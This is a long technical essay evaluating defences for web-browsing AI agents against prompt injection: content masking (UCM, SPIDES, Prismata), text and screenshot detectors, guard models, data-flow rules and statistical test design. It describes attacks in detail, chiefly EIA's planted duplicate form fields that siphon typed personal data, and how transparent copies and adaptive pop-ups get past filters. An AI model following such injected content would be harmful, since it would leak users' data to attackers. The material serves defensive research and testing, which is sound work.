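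UCM, described in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It replaces each piece of untrusted content with a placeholder before the agent sees the page. On the checkout page, the agent would see the delivery form as usual, but each review would appear only as a name and number, such as "id: review:1", so the agent would know where the review is but not what it contains.

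If the task depends on a review, the agent asks an isolated model a question, specifying the placeholder and the type of answer it wants: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a list. The isolated model reads the hidden text and may write down its reasoning, but the agent receives only the answer, and only if it fits the type. A review can therefore change the answer from 4 to 5, but it can't pass on a sentence telling the agent to visit another site. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element and offer at most ten options, which makes it harder to extract free text piece by piece.

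Some tasks need free text. On GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, the agent couldn't report a contributor's name or email address through typed answers. Nikolić and colleagues let it request free text in such cases, provided the user approved the answer first. This restored the agent's full success rate but made the user responsible for spotting malicious answers.

On ten purpose-built websites, UCM left task success roughly unchanged and raised the median cost per task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original. Around 15% of tasks cost less with UCM. Nikolić and colleagues attribute these savings to a less cluttered page, which led the agent, for example, to use a search filter instead of scrolling through a long list.

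### Where the labels come from

UCM's guarantee depends on correct labels. Nikolić and colleagues distinguish an active honest owner, who labels the site's untrusted regions, from a passive one, who is not hostile but provides no labels. An owner can label these regions with CSS selectors, which match page elements by features such as class name. For GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, 15 to 30 selectors per site were enough.

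When the owner is passive, a language model proposes the selectors. It receives the page's structure with all text replaced by a note of its length, so the wording of a hostile review can't influence it. Nikolić and colleagues grouped elements into types by tag and class, then compared the model's results with their own labels. The model missed no untrusted types on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com, and about 10% on GitLab. The GitLab figure is 8.5% if the total also includes trusted types that the model masked by mistake.

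They also tested what happens when UCM wrongly treats the element containing an attack as trusted. The original WASP attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers rewrote them so that the agent had to read the hostile text to complete its task, and disguised the text as a note from the user. For three of the twelve attacks, another model revised the wording after each failure. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, 8% with a warning in the prompt, and 0% with UCM. When UCM wrongly trusted the element, the rate was 6%.

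As long as the labels are right, the 0% follows from the design, because the instruction never reaches the agent. The 6% depends on how well the model resists text it can read, so a stronger attack could raise it. Nikolić and colleagues say that one wrong label leaves UCM roughly as effective as an ordinary warning. With twelve attacks, the gap between 6% and 17% is little more than one attack.

### When the answer is the wrong value

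A typed answer can also be false. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to the project "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the agent goes down the list, asking the isolated model whether each project is "dotfiles", and stops at the first yes. An attacker's project higher up the list causes the model to answer yes falsely, and the agent invites Marko to the wrong project even though no instruction from the attacker has reached it.

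This resembles a planted field because it puts a rival candidate next to the genuine one and relies on the agent taking the first match. The proposed remedy, which resembles duplicate detection, is for the agent to ask about all the candidates and treat more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

To look for such attacks, Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could dictate every typed answer on GitLab. Most of the attacks it found would only stop the agent from finishing its work. Two were security risks. One involved the wrong project, and the other added the wrong person as a contributor. Both require the attacker to anticipate the user's task.

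In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the weakness with 56 attacks across 28 imitation websites. In their tests, too, the attacker could dictate the output of any model that had read hostile content. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks on UCM succeeded, depending on the model, all by supplying false data. The test was not independent, because Zverev helped develop both systems. SPIDES blocked every attack by tracking what the agent had read. After the agent looks at an untrusted value, SPIDES asks the user to approve any later action that could have serious consequences on a trusted site. It asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

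Choudhary and colleagues also criticize UCM for not limiting what the agent may do with an answer. They show why protecting the agent's plan isn't enough. An earlier system wrote its whole plan before reading any page, but still used a model to find each button on the screen, a step called grounding. In 4 of 5 runs, hostile content made that model return the position of another post's downvote button when the plan called for an upvote. EIA exploits the same weakness in SeeAct. Choudhary and colleagues' system, Secure-CUA, therefore masks untrusted content during grounding as well as planning. Averaged over three models, it completed 53.55% of 400 WebArena tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent.

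### What happens to EIA's field

Suppose a contaminated library adds EIA's copy just above the genuine name field. Neither Villa and colleagues nor Nikolić and colleagues tested this, so what follows is inferred from how their systems work.

In Prismata, the copy has the same critical path as the genuine field: page, main, form, input. Everything above the copy belongs to the shop, so nothing in the top-down labelling indicates that an outsider wrote it. The action gate reads the copy's own label, in which the attacker has named exactly the data the order requires. Both checks give full permission, so the agent can type into the copy even though the lower of the two permissions applies.

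This is Case 3, where the attacker's text is on the path and no cue comes before it. It was rare in the corpus partly because ordinary users can't add an input to a shop's delivery form, but a hostile library can add one to every checkout page that loads it. Prismata's code drops some invisible parts of the page to save time, which might remove a transparent copy, depending on how the code defines invisible. That protection would depend on visibility, so a visible copy would still pass.

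UCM masks only content that someone has labelled as untrusted. The owner's selectors cover reviews and adverts, so a new input in the delivery form stays unmasked. EIA's transparent label would not reach the agent in Nikolić and colleagues' tests, but only because that agent works from screenshots. Screenshots wouldn't help against a visible copy or a transparent one placed over the genuine box. If an agent combined UCM's labels with a list of DOM elements, the transparent copy would be listed as trusted.

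*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes reversing the default by masking everything except the regions that a rule identifies as trusted. This is safer when somebody forgets to label a review section, but a rule that matches the genuine field would probably match a mirrored copy too.

A hostile script could also attack the labels directly. UCM's labels are attributes in the page, and a script with full rights can add, change or delete attributes. SPIDES also keeps its labels in the DOM, and Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that scripts injected into the page and attacks through the software supply chain undermine it.

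### Why the authors assume an honest owner

Both systems were designed for honest sites that carry hostile content from other people. Nikolić and colleagues assume that site owners put nothing hostile in the regions they control, and they exclude attacks that rewrite the DOM while the page is running. Villa and colleagues assume that the site is benign and that any attacker's script is confined to a frame. Liao and colleagues instead assume that a malicious developer or a contaminated library has changed the site's own page.

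Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest site owner because a guarantee has to rest on something trusted, and they consider this the least demanding option. They argue that visiting an outright malicious site is unsafe anyway, because the page can do harm as soon as it loads. They also cite an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, and point out that established organisations with a reputation to protect run most of those domains. An agent could apply UCM to an approved list of sites and use weaker defences elsewhere. Villa and colleagues leave scripts that run with the page's full rights to conventional web defences, because such scripts are conventional web attacks.

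These are reasonable grounds for trusting a large shop not to rob its customers, but much weaker grounds for trusting everything on its page. Large organisations use outside libraries too, and a contaminated library can put a hostile field in an honest owner's delivery form. As Nikolić and colleagues word it, the honest-owner assumption covers only what the owner does. The guarantee requires a page free of hostile additions, which only the separate exclusion of DOM rewriting ensures.

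Even if a malicious site is unsafe with or without a filter, a filter that stopped the agent from typing in a card number would still be useful. The page can do some kinds of harm on loading, but it can't obtain a card number that only the agent has until the agent types it.

The table applies both systems to the attackers described earlier, assuming correct labels.

| Attacker | Prismata | UCM |
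|---|---|---|
| Site owner or developer | Doesn't stop a field in the site's own form | Doesn't stop it |
| Author of a contaminated library | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Third party loaded as a script | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Third party confined to a frame | Removes or locks the field if a cue identifies the frame as external | Hides the field if the frame has a label |
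| User or seller who posts content | Removes or locks the field if a cue comes before it | Hides the field if the region has a label |

Prismata and UCM differ substantially only in the last two rows, where Prismata needs a cue in the page's structure and UCM needs a label. Both also help against posts that contain no field but lure the agent into typing its user's details into a public comment box. UCM hides the post, and Prismata locks the comment box if the task doesn't call for a comment. Both systems should also make it harder to use the forged element lists that Choi and colleagues hid in product reviews. UCM keeps the list from the agent, while Prismata may leave the text readable but blocks clicks on elements outside the task.

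The related systems share the gap in the first three rows, at least for sites the user trusts. Choudhary and colleagues assume a trusted application developer, and *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* assumes that attackers on trusted sites can add only user content. SPIDES does somewhat better against a dishonest owner, because it treats every element as untrusted and ignores the site's labels unless the site is on the user's list of trusted sites. But a well-known shop with a contaminated library would normally be on that list.

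### Could the browser record who added a field?

The browser runs the library's script, so in principle it could record which script inserted each element. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) argues that the browser itself would have to make this record, because a hostile script with the page's permissions can fake any attribution made within the page.

Knowing the source would still not show whether to trust it. Sites deliberately load outside libraries, and many use them to build their genuine forms. *WebMCP-Phalanx* points out that a browser can't distinguish the libraries a site trusts from those it merely loads, so the site would have to declare which ones it trusts. Even that would not help if a library the site had declared trustworthy was contaminated.

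A declaration about fields might work better than one about libraries. The shop's server could send a list of the inputs that the delivery form should contain, separately from the page, as sites already do with rules about which scripts may run. The agent would then refuse to type into any unlisted input. A script in the page couldn't alter the list if the browser had already received it and kept it out of the script's reach. The script could still try to pass off its copy of a field as the listed one, so the browser would have to tie each entry to one particular element. A rogue developer who can edit the list on the server would defeat this protection completely.

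## Add checks on the agent and on what it may type

If the copied "recipient name" field gets past the filter, the agent still has to pick it, the agent's software has to type the name into it, and a script has to send the name to the attacker. A defender can add a check at each of these steps.

### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest check to add is a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any task. Liao and colleagues tried three versions on SeeAct, running on GPT-4V. The warnings mentioned prompt injection and told the agent to avoid elements and actions not typically found on websites. They barely changed the success rates of mirror injection and the faint variant.

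Liao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The planted field's label reads like harmless guidance, so a model checking for harmful instructions doesn't find any. The model also lacks clear information about what a normal website should contain, which it would need to follow the warning. Better knowledge of websites might not help much on the checkout page, though. Delivery forms typically have a recipient name field, so the copy is unusual only because it's a duplicate.

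Later tests used other attacks, not planted fields, and their results are mixed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, tested a warning against visible malicious instructions on three websites. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack success rate fell from 16.7% to 5.6% on the BBC's site but rose from 31.7% to 42.2% on Amazon's. With Gemini 2.0 Pro, it was at least 84% on all three sites, with or without the warning. In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), the agents Browser-use and Agent-E did better, rejecting most simple injections once their prompts included defences. Kerboua and colleagues' warning also stopped every banner and pop-up attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a warning can work when the attack contains a recognisable instruction, but not reliably.

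Developers can also train a model to give its instructions priority over anything it reads on a page. Liao and colleagues caution that doing this indiscriminately would make agents worse at using websites, because labels are page content too, and an agent has to follow the genuine ones to know where to enter a name.

### Scanners that read the page's text

VirusTotal, a widely used malware scanner, flagged none of the pages that Liao and colleagues had altered. They explain that such tools look for malicious code, whereas EIA adds ordinary sentences. The full attack also needs a script to send out the typed text, but that script is not easy to recognise as hostile either, because many legitimate pages send text to a server as the user types, for example to suggest addresses.

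Detectors made for language models examine the sentences themselves. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 248 texts from EIA. Human annotators had found explicit instructions in 62 of the texts and none in the other 186.

| Detector | Caught, with explicit instruction | Caught, without | False alarms on ordinary interface text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 92% | 0% | 0.07% |
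| PromptGuard | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |
| DataSentinel | 98% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Known-answer detection | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Embedding classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alarm if any of the five objects | 100% | 0% | 1.3% |

The fake alert that demands the user's whole request is an explicit instruction, but the label on the copied name field only describes what belongs there, so the label presumably falls in the group that every detector missed. Combining the detectors didn't help, because they all depend on the same cue. They detected none of the 186 texts in that group, which puts the true detection rate for similar texts below about 2%.

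A defender could train a detector on EIA's own labels. Liu and colleagues found that such training often helps against the attack it used but carries over poorly to others. A classifier trained on one set of malicious forum posts caught 90% of posts of that kind and none from any other attack.

False alarms would also affect a larger share of pages than the reported rates suggest, because those rates are per text. On comment pages, the combined detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of the texts, and a page had 6.7 texts on average. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would wrongly flag 15.5% of such pages if the errors were independent.

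### Why a screenshot is not enough

Some detectors receive only the screenshot. Write D for any detector of this kind, and suppose that the planted field is transparent and fitted so well that it leaves no gap. The altered markup h′ then produces the same picture as the original markup h, so

> φ(h′) = φ(h), and therefore D(φ(h′)) = D(φ(h))

The detector gives the same result for the attacked page as for the clean one, so it can catch the attack only on pages where it would have raised a false alarm on the clean version. A better model inside the detector wouldn't change that. A badly fitted field could be detected by the white space it leaves, but many clean pages also have odd gaps.

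Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample in *SnapGuard*. Their detector uses only screenshots, and it caught 80% of the EIA screenshots in their test. It combines two signals. The first is how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image, because injected content tends to look smoother than a real page. The second is suspicious text. The software inverts near-white areas to bring out faint text, reads the text, and searches it for phrases such as requests for credentials or orders to override instructions.

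But SnapGuard's test images follow Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which has no screenshots for the EIA texts without explicit instructions because those texts don't change how the page looks. The benchmark's EIA screenshots come from the other 62 texts, each placed in eight positions. The 80% is therefore evidence about visible alerts, not an invisible name field. SnapGuard also wrongly flagged 14% of clean screenshots. GPT-4o, asked to look for attacks in the same images, matched the 80% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with SnapGuard's 1.8.

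### Guard models that also read the markup

A guard model is a second model that monitors the agent. Chen and colleagues' WebAgentGuard receives the screenshot, the page's text and the user's request, and decides whether the agent's next action may go ahead. If it refuses, the software asks the user whether to overrule it or let the task end. The guard runs while the agent is choosing its action. It takes 2.2 or 3.2 seconds, depending on its size, and the agent takes at least 5.4, so the guard adds no meaningful delay.

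The two versions of WebAgentGuard flagged 95.7% and 93.7% of EIA pages, and GPT-4.1 flagged 97.4%. These are the highest EIA detection rates in these studies, but I would not rely on them for planted fields.

The test included no clean pages, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test with pop-ups on popular websites, the larger version wrongly flagged about 8% of clean pages, a rate inferred from the published scores. If those errors were independent, a 15-step task would have about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm.

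The EIA pages in this test also seem to have been easy to detect. Meta's small Prompt Guard 2 classifier flagged 92.8% of them but none of the pages from the other attack benchmark, so it wasn't flagging everything. In Liu and colleagues' test, the same classifier caught every EIA text with an explicit instruction and none without one. The most likely explanation is that most of Chen and colleagues' EIA pages contained the fake alert. Chen and colleagues also removed all tag attributes from their training pages, reasoning that agents don't perceive them directly. Mirror injection puts its instruction in an attribute, so those pages would not have prepared the guard for a mirrored field either.

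Other guards check the action the agent proposes. Luo and colleagues compared several with their own system, AGrail, on the 100 successful EIA attacks and 30 clean actions described earlier.

| Guard | Grounding attacks missed | Generation attacks missed | Clean actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 90% | 0 of 30 |
| AgentMonitor with GPT-4o | 58% | 40% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-4o alone | 42% | 16% | 10 of 30 |
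| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 40% | 28% | 13 of 30 |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 8% | 26% | 7 of 30 |
| AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 28% | 4 of 30 |

Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, was almost useless here. The strong models working alone blocked more than half of the grounding attacks, but also at least a third of the clean actions. AGrail did far better against grounding attacks, probably because it includes the detector that compares rival fields. A guard built for planted fields can therefore catch many of them, but it also blocks some legitimate orders.

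*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a new benchmark for detectors, pairs each attacked page with a clean control and supplies both in several views. This makes it easier to tell whether a detector is reacting to the injection or to something else on the page.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule out any class of attack, and that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. The remaining checks don't depend on recognising an attack.

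### Limits on what the software types

EIA's script doesn't wait for a click, so a check on the "Continue to payment" button would come too late. The agent's software has to run its check before it types the first character.

The agent could be allowed to enter personal data only on approved sites, much as a password manager fills in a password only on the site it belongs to. This would protect the user on a scam site but not on the checkout page, where the planted field is on the page of a genuine, approved shop.

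The software could also check where a form sends its data, and refuse to type if the address belongs to an outsider. This would stop a planted form that relies on ordinary submission, but not EIA, whose script doesn't use the form's address.

A third option is to keep sensitive values away from the model. The model writes a placeholder for the card number, and the software substitutes the real number as it types. A fake alert that asks for the user's whole request then gets only the placeholder. But if the agent chooses a planted card field, the software will type the real number into it, unless another rule restricts which fields may receive the number.

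Such a rule could work for card numbers at shops that use a payment company's protected frame. The software would release the number only into a frame from that company's address, so a planted card field elsewhere on the page wouldn't receive it. The rule wouldn't work at shops that collect card numbers on their own page, and names and addresses rarely have a protected frame.

Google Chrome also places limits of this kind on agents, and Nikolić and colleagues describe two mechanisms. A trusted model vets each action and is isolated from web content so that text on a page can't mislead it. Agent Origin Sets restrict the agent to data from sites relevant to the task, and the agent's model doesn't receive frames from unrelated origins. An origin is roughly the web address that a page or frame comes from.

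On the checkout page, the origin limit should hide a field inside an unrelated advert's frame. EIA's copy of the name field is part of the shop's own page, so the limit would not hide it. The separate model could confirm that typing the recipient's name suits the task, but without page content it may be unable to identify which of the two name fields the agent has chosen.

Origin limits are better suited to attacks that send the agent to another site. *Building Browser Agents* describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave, in which hidden text on a page made Perplexity's Comet browser fetch one-time passwords from the user's email, although the user had asked only for a summary of the page. An agent confined to the shop's site couldn't have opened the mailbox.

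### Asking the user

The software can also ask the user before it types. Liao and colleagues recommend close supervision for tasks that involve personal data, including asking permission before the agent enters sensitive information, and more freedom for tasks that only look things up. They acknowledge that this won't always be practical, because someone who books a flight through an agent while driving can't keep checking the screen, and what a person searches for can be private too.

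They also doubt that people who do watch the agent notice much. A user may never scroll down to a faint alert at the bottom of a page, and a well-fitted invisible field leaves almost nothing to see. They compare this to an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature in which users copied text from a hostile site into the chat without noticing the instruction inside it.

A confirmation question can have the same weakness. If the software asks whether it may type "Jane Doe" into "Recipient name" on the shop's site, the user will approve, because the question is the same for the real field and the planted copy. A better question would include a picture of the page with the chosen field outlined. An outline around blank space would reveal an invisible copy, though software that can draw the outline could also run the visibility tests and refuse by itself. If both name fields are visible, the user would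 at least see that there are two.

Asking the user to confirm what the agent types should work much better against attempts to steal the whole request. The user would see a long passage about to go into a name field, which most people would find strange. Software could catch the simplest cases without the user by comparing the text with the original request, but an attacker could evade this check by asking the agent for a summary or translation.

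The argument for confirming only sensitive entries is that people stop reading questions that appear too often. Asking about every field on a checkout form could mean five or more questions per order, most of them about harmless text. Entering a card number or uploading a passport scan justifies an interruption, and so does sending any personal data to a site for the first time.

WebAgentGuard prompts the user only when its guard flags a page. This keeps the number of prompts down, but the user gets no warning of an attack the guard misses. On ordinary WebArena tasks, the guard slightly reduced the agent's success rate. Letting the user give a wrongly flagged page one-time approval recovered part of the loss.

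### Rules on where the data goes

The last opportunity for a check comes after the agent has typed the name, when the page tries to send it. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a system that enforces rules on HTTP requests, the messages a browser uses to fetch and send data. Without any changes to the agent, the system intercepts requests in a browser session reserved for the agent, identifies the action each one performs, such as a purchase, and applies the rules approved for the task.

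Suppose the policy for this order allows requests only to the shop and its payment company, and covers requests from the page's scripts as well as those the agent triggers. The agent types Jane Doe into the planted copy. When the script tries to send the name to an outside address, the system blocks the request. The agent has still typed into the wrong field, but the attacker doesn't receive the name. The same rule would also stop a script from sending out what it reads in the genuine field, which no candidate filter can do.

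A policy this strict would break many shops, because their pages load images, chat widgets and visitor statistics from other companies. Data could leak through any address the policy allows. For instance, an attacker might open an account with an allowed statistics service and have the script send the name there.

The script could also send the name out through the shop's own site. A rogue developer might have it send the name to an address on the shop's server that they can read, and an outside attacker might have it post the name as a product review. The table compares the checks for both routes, assuming the agent has already chosen the copy.

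| Check | Script sends the name to an outside address | Script sends the name through the shop's site |
|---|---|---|
| Type only on approved sites | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Check the form's stated address | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Ask the user before typing | Stops it only if the user notices the wrong field | Stops it only if the user notices the wrong field |
| Restrict requests by address | Stops it, unless the policy allows the address | Doesn't stop it |
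| Restrict requests by action | Stops it if the policy blocks unrecognised requests | Can stop a review, but probably not a fake checkout step |

In the last row, ceLLMate's translation of requests into actions could help. Posting a review is a different action from placing an order, so the policy for this task can forbid reviews. A rogue developer can avoid that rule by disguising the theft as part of the checkout, such as a request that checks the delivery address. The shop needs the name to send the game, so a rule that blocked every request containing the name would also block the order.

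## Test whether the filter works

The published tests mostly used pop-ups, banners or injected instructions, so a defender who relies on a candidate filter has to test it with planted fields. The test needs only copies of pages that the tester controls, invented personal data, and a log of what the agent receives and does, not real customers or a live shop.

### Build the pages

A good test starts with a list of every step in which the agent types a name, address, email address or card number while performing tasks for its users. Saved pages are enough for testing single steps, but testing an order through to completion requires a working form with a server behind it. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues (2026) ran their attacks in The Zoo, a set of linked imitation websites that a tester can reset to the same state before each run.

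The tester also needs a second server to act as the attacker's server and collect whatever the planted field sends. If every trial uses a different invented name, the tester can tell which trial each name received there came from.

The test pages should include genuine forms that a filter could easily damage, such as those with separate billing and delivery names, a second field for confirming the email address, a restyled checkbox or a transparent input for a login code.

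### Repeat the same steps in four rounds

| Round | Pages | Filter | What the round measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Off | How often the agent gets the step right |
| 2 | With planted fields | Off | Whether the attack works on this agent |
| 3 | Clean, then with planted fields | On | What the filter removes and what it breaks |
| 4 | With planted fields adapted to the filter | On | What an attacker who knows the filter can achieve |

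Round 2 is needed to check whether the agent ignores the planted fields even without the filter. If it does, round 3 can't show that the filter reduces theft.

The planted fields should vary in how they are built (three ways), where they sit (four positions) and how visible they are (six degrees or methods of hiding), which makes 72 versions. Testing each version on 50 steps would take 3,600 agent runs per round. The tester can avoid many of these runs by first passing all 3,600 pages through the filter alone and checking which planted fields remain in the list. The agent can then be run on the pages where the field remains and on a sample of the others.

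A similar shortcut works for genuine fields. Villa and colleagues took tasks that the agent had completed without an attack or a defence and checked whether Prismata would have blocked each action. This method removes random variation between agent runs but somewhat exaggerates the damage from filtering, because an agent that loses one route through a site may find another.

Clean pages alone are too easy a test for false alarms. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on the attack pop-ups from their benchmark, and the attack success rate on a browser-use agent fell from 87.0% to 0%. When they replaced the hostile pop-ups with legitimate notices in the same format, the retrained detector flagged 76.7% of them, compared with 1.1% before retraining. It had apparently learned to recognise the pop-ups' appearance. The equivalent test for a candidate filter is a page with a second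 name field that the site needs.

### Record six outcomes

| Outcome | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Planted field offered | Look for it in the exact input the model receives after filtering |
| Planted field chosen | Compare the agent's chosen element with the planted one |
| Data typed | Compare the field's contents with the invented data |
| Data sent | Check the tester's collecting server |
| Genuine field kept | Check that it is still in the list and the agent can type into it |
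| Task completed | Check that the order arrived with the right details |

A single attack success rate combines the first four outcomes and leaves out the last two. Suppose three filters each went through 100 trials with a planted name field, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted field offered | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Planted field chosen | 8 | 8 | 8 |
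| Data typed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Data sent | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Genuine field kept | 99 | 100 | 30 |
| Task completed | 90 | 91 | 26 |

The attack success rate was 8% with all three filters. Filter A removed 90 of the planted fields, and the agent fell for most of the rest. Filter B removed nothing, so the low rate is due to the agent and could rise with a different model or a more convincing label. Filter C removed as many planted fields as Filter A but usually removed the genuine field too. A study that reported only the attack success rate would give a defender no reason to prefer Filter A.

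Counting only whether the attacker achieved the final goal can hide a leak. EIA reports a 0% success rate for stealing the whole request with an invisible field, but the agent was still typing personal data into that field. Liao and colleagues could see this because they separately recorded which field the agent chose.

### When an attack fails without the filter's help

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, some attacks failed without any defence acting. For each attack, they recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action. With no defence, the browser-use agent always reached the page, but in 15.3% of runs it did nothing there, and in another 0.8% it interacted without completing the action. The results were identical with three of the detectors, which never raised an alarm. Someone who saw only the results for one of these detectors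 might credit it with stopping 16% of the attacks.

Some attacks fail because the task is hard. In one test by Syros and colleagues, the attacker wanted the agent to set up a connection that would forward a software project's activity to an outsider. An agent running on GPT-4o adopted this goal in 4 of 5 runs but never completed the setup. The researchers attribute this to the long form involved, so a better agent might well have succeeded.

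Villa and colleagues therefore report a defence success rate, the share of steps in which Prismata removed or locked the injected content, alongside the attack success rate. Prismata's defence success rate was 88.4% against pop-ups that offered a shortcut, so it missed 11.6%, yet only 2.1% of the attacks succeeded. If the two rates count comparable events, the agent ignored most of the pop-ups that Prismata missed. The miss rate is more useful than the attack success rate for judging a candidate filter because it depends less on the agent's model.

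### How many trials are enough

For a measured rate *p* from *n* independent trials, the usual approximate 95% interval is

> p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

EIA's best-known result is a 70% attack success rate over 177 steps. The formula gives a range of about 63% to 77%, but the true uncertainty is larger. Some steps come from the same websites and tasks, so they aren't fully independent. The 70% is also the highest of 72 rates (three models, three methods and eight positions), and the highest of many measurements tends to be partly luck. A tester who picks the most effective placement this way should measure it again on new steps.

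The formula breaks down when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval of zero width. Instead, ask how high the true rate *q* could be before a run of *n* failures became too unlikely. Setting that chance at 5% gives

> (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials, *q* is about 14%. This is a one-sided bound; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 17%. In Villa and colleagues' adaptive test, for example, none of the three attacks succeeded in 20 tasks. Without Prismata, the same attacks had succeeded in 65% to 100% of tasks. The test therefore showed that Prismata helped, but 20 tasks were far too few to show that the remaining risk was negligible.

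Prismata's WASP result, a drop from 1 successful attack in 21 attempts to none in 21, is almost no evidence that the defence works. If Prismata had no effect and exactly one of the 42 attempts was going to succeed, that success would land in the unprotected group half the time. With 21 attempts per group and no successes under the defence, at least 5 attacks on the undefended agent would have to succeed before a difference that large had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance.

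Running the same steps with and without the filter allows a more sensitive comparison that counts only the steps where the outcome changed. If the filter had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely. Six changes all favouring the filter would then have a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. For five changes, the probability would be about 6%.

A test can also include many trials but few different pages. Syros and colleagues tested existing detectors on 817 attacked page states, which they made by inserting different messages into 31 recorded states. Running the agent 100 times on one checkout page mostly measures how consistently it behaves on that page. Running it twice on each of 50 different pages would show more about how it behaves in other shops.

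### From one field to a whole form

Suppose a form has ten fields, a library has planted a copy beside each, and the chance of losing the data for any one field is *q*. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of losing at least one item is

> 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

The table combines this with the bound for tests in which every attack failed.

| Trials with no successful attack | Highest plausible rate per field | Chance of at least one loss on a ten-field form |
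|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 177 | 1.7% | 16% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

Independence between fields is a strong assumption. The same weakness in the filter could expose all ten fields at once. The chance of any loss would then be no higher than for one field, but each loss would include everything on the form. Testing whole forms removes the need for this assumption. No losses on 299 independently chosen ten-field forms would put the loss rate below about 1% per form, however the fields are connected.

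The same arithmetic applies to genuine fields. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of them, independently, would damage about one ten-field form in ten.

### Adapt the attack to the filter

In the last round, a tester who has been given a description of the filter's rules, preferably not the person who built it, tries to get a planted field past it. The tester chooses a starting version, checks whether the field survived and what the agent did, and revises the version for the next attempt. The tester sets the number of attempts in advance and reports it, since a filter that withstands ten attempts may not withstand a thousand. The final rate should come from fresh runs, because the search will have favoured versions that succeeded by chance.

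If a visibility filter is ordinary code, an attacker can search especially quickly for fields that get past it. Anyone with a copy of the filter can check a field against it without running a language model, so a test that limits the attacker to ten attempts would make the filter look more effective than it is. Searching for fields that get past a model-based filter takes more computation, and the filter's answers can vary between runs.

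The tester should also set some pages aside and not use them to improve the filter. Otherwise the filter may learn to recognise the test pages, as the retrained WARD detector apparently did.

### What adaptive tests have found

Zhang and colleagues' AdaptiveVPI is a benchmark for this kind of testing, though it uses visible pop-ups. It combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes into 180 pages for each type of agent, with three runs per page. The pop-ups imitate routine messages, such as a notice that the session has expired. Clicking the button downloads a file or opens an attacker's page that prompts the agent to sign in or grant a permission. An attack succeeds if, before the defence intervenes, the agent requests the file, types anything into the sign-in page or grants the permission.

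In the adaptive version, the attacker was a language model that received a plain description of the defence and the defence's responses to earlier attempts. It could change the pop-up's wording and some background settings, with at most ten attempts per page. The agents and the attacker ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences.

| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed attack | Browser-use agent, adapted attack | Computer-use agent, fixed attack | Computer-use agent, adapted attack |
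|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both types of agent, averaged over all the defences tested. Some of these rates are higher than with no defence, presumably because the rewriting also made the pop-ups more persuasive. The increase in success from fixed to adapted attacks therefore doesn't measure evasion alone.

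SnapGuard, the screenshot detector, had by far the best result against the fixed pages, partly because of how those pages looked. Nearly all its alarms came from its check on image complexity, and plain borders in the browser-use agent's screenshots had pushed most pages below that check's threshold. Most of SnapGuard's advantage disappeared on the adapted pages.

DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task, had the lowest adapted rate on the browser-use agent, but it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. In-Context Defense, which had cut mirror injection to 3.5% with GPT-4o, gave the browser-use agent no protection here, even against the fixed pages. The earlier result therefore doesn't apply everywhere, though either the different model or the different attack could explain the gap.

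The choice of fixed attack affected the results as much as adaptation did. On an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the harmful task, SnapGuard, DeAction and both versions of WARD all reduced successful attacks on the browser-use agent to zero. WARD stopped almost no attacks with less explicit wording, even before any adaptation, and the label on a planted field is less explicit still.

Changing the model didn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues tested the pages that had worked against Qwen on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with the same defences in place. The attacks' average success rate was between 83.9% and 94.7%. An attacker could therefore prepare pages using one model and use them against another, though all three models are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

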